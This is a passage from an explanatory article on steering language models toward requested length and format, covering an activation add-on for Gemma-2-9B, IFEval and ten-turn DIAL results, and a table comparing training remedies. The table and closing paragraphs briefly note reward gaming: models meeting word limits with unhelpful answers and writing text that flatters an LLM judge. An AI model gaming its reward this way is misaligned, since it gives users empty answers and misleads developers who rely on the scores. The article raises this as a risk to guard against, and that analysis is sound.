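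Each π is the probability of a possible next token, and α is the strength of the request. At α = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary response to the request, and higher values push the model further from its default. Suppose the next token has a 40% chance of starting a bullet when the request is absent and a 10% chance when it is present. At α = 0.5 the chance is about 21%, and at α = 2 it is about 2%.

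Using this formula directly means running the model twice for every token. The researchers instead trained a small add-on to imitate the result. It takes the request and the chosen strength as input, then adjusts the model's internal state at one layer for each token, leaving its weights unchanged. With the add-on, Gemma-2-9B kept at least 96% of its normal speed in the faster of two software systems.

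In one example, Gemma wrote 227 words about how vaccines work, and 40 when the prompt also said "Keep it short". When the request went only to the add-on, Gemma wrote 144 words at a strength of 0.5, 40 at 1, 26 at 1.5 and 23 at 2. Adjusting the strength gives finer control than the word "short" allows, although the researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect.

They also ran IFEval on six models, giving the request both in the prompt and to the add-on. At a strength of 1, compliance with length constraints rose by 6 to 11 points in every model. Compliance with format constraints stayed the same in two models, rose by less than four points in three, and rose by 16.5 points in the sixth. The add-on had been trained on all of IFEval's constraint types. On types outside its training, the same combination changed overall compliance by less than five points in either direction.

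### Steering over ten turns

In the ten-turn test in *DIAL*, each conversation had a concept for the model to weave into its answers, such as characters from superhero stories, and judges scored how clearly each reply expressed it. The test did not involve length or formatting.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Add-on, strength 2 | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
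| Altered weights, strength stated once | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Instruction repeated at every turn | – | – | 1.27 |
| Instruction repeated, plus add-on | – | – | 1.62 |

*Expression of the concept by Gemma-2-9B, from 0 to 2, from *DIAL*. Without any instruction, the score at turn 10 was 0.16.*

By the tenth turn, the instruction in the first message had almost no effect. The add-on kept some of its effect, but less than half. In the third row, the researchers altered the model's weights instead, and the model read the desired strength from a line at the start of its first reply. It lost the concept as soon as that line was no longer next to the text it was writing.

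The sharp drop at turn 2 may exaggerate how much the add-on helps, because Gemma may have treated the instruction as applying mainly to the first answer. Compliance declined gradually in SEQUOR, where models were explicitly told to follow a constraint in every reply.

The original add-on had learned only from single replies. The researchers then trained a version with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests. Its overall score, which also reflects fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor instead of four.

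Repeating the instruction at every turn gave an overall score of 1.34 at turn 10, almost as good as the improved add-on's. Steering would save the user from repeating the request, but only a developer with access to the model's internals can provide it.

Strong steering can also make the writing less coherent. In a separate test of personas such as "humorous", judges rated Gemma's coherence at 84 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt and 68 with the same prompt plus the add-on at a strength of 2.

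### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | What it changes | Longest conversations tested | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the reward model | The default | Single replies | Crude length penalties can make answers overconfident |
| Preference pairs with length limits | Response to requests | Single replies | Short answers that say little |
| Rewards from programs | Response to requests | One rewrite | Constraints met, question unanswered |
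| Length reward and counting | Response to requests | Single replies | Losses on other tasks |
| Rewards from written criteria | Response to requests | About 8–11 turns, last reply only | Text that flatters the judge |
| Steering with an add-on | Response to requests | Ten turns | Less coherent writing at high strength |

Correcting the reward model is the only method meant to make replies shorter or plainer by default. That helps people who would otherwise have to ask for brevity, but a user who wants 60 words still has to say so. The other methods suit that user better, and they allow a fuller answer when someone wants one.

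Using a word-counting program to train a model to follow an 80-word limit is safe only if something else checks that the answers are useful. Otherwise, the model can learn to meet the limit with unhelpful answers. An LLM judge can check usefulness, but developers then have to watch for replies that score well for other reasons, such as length.

None of these methods has been trained and tested on the kind of conversation where users complain of drift, in which the assistant writes every reply itself and a request for short, plain prose stays in force. Developers could build such training from conversations like SEQUOR's, using a program to count the words in every reply and a judge to decide whether it reads as prose and answers the question. This seems worth trying because the steering add-on improved after a little training with earlier turns, although that result comes from a small model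 and a different kind of request.
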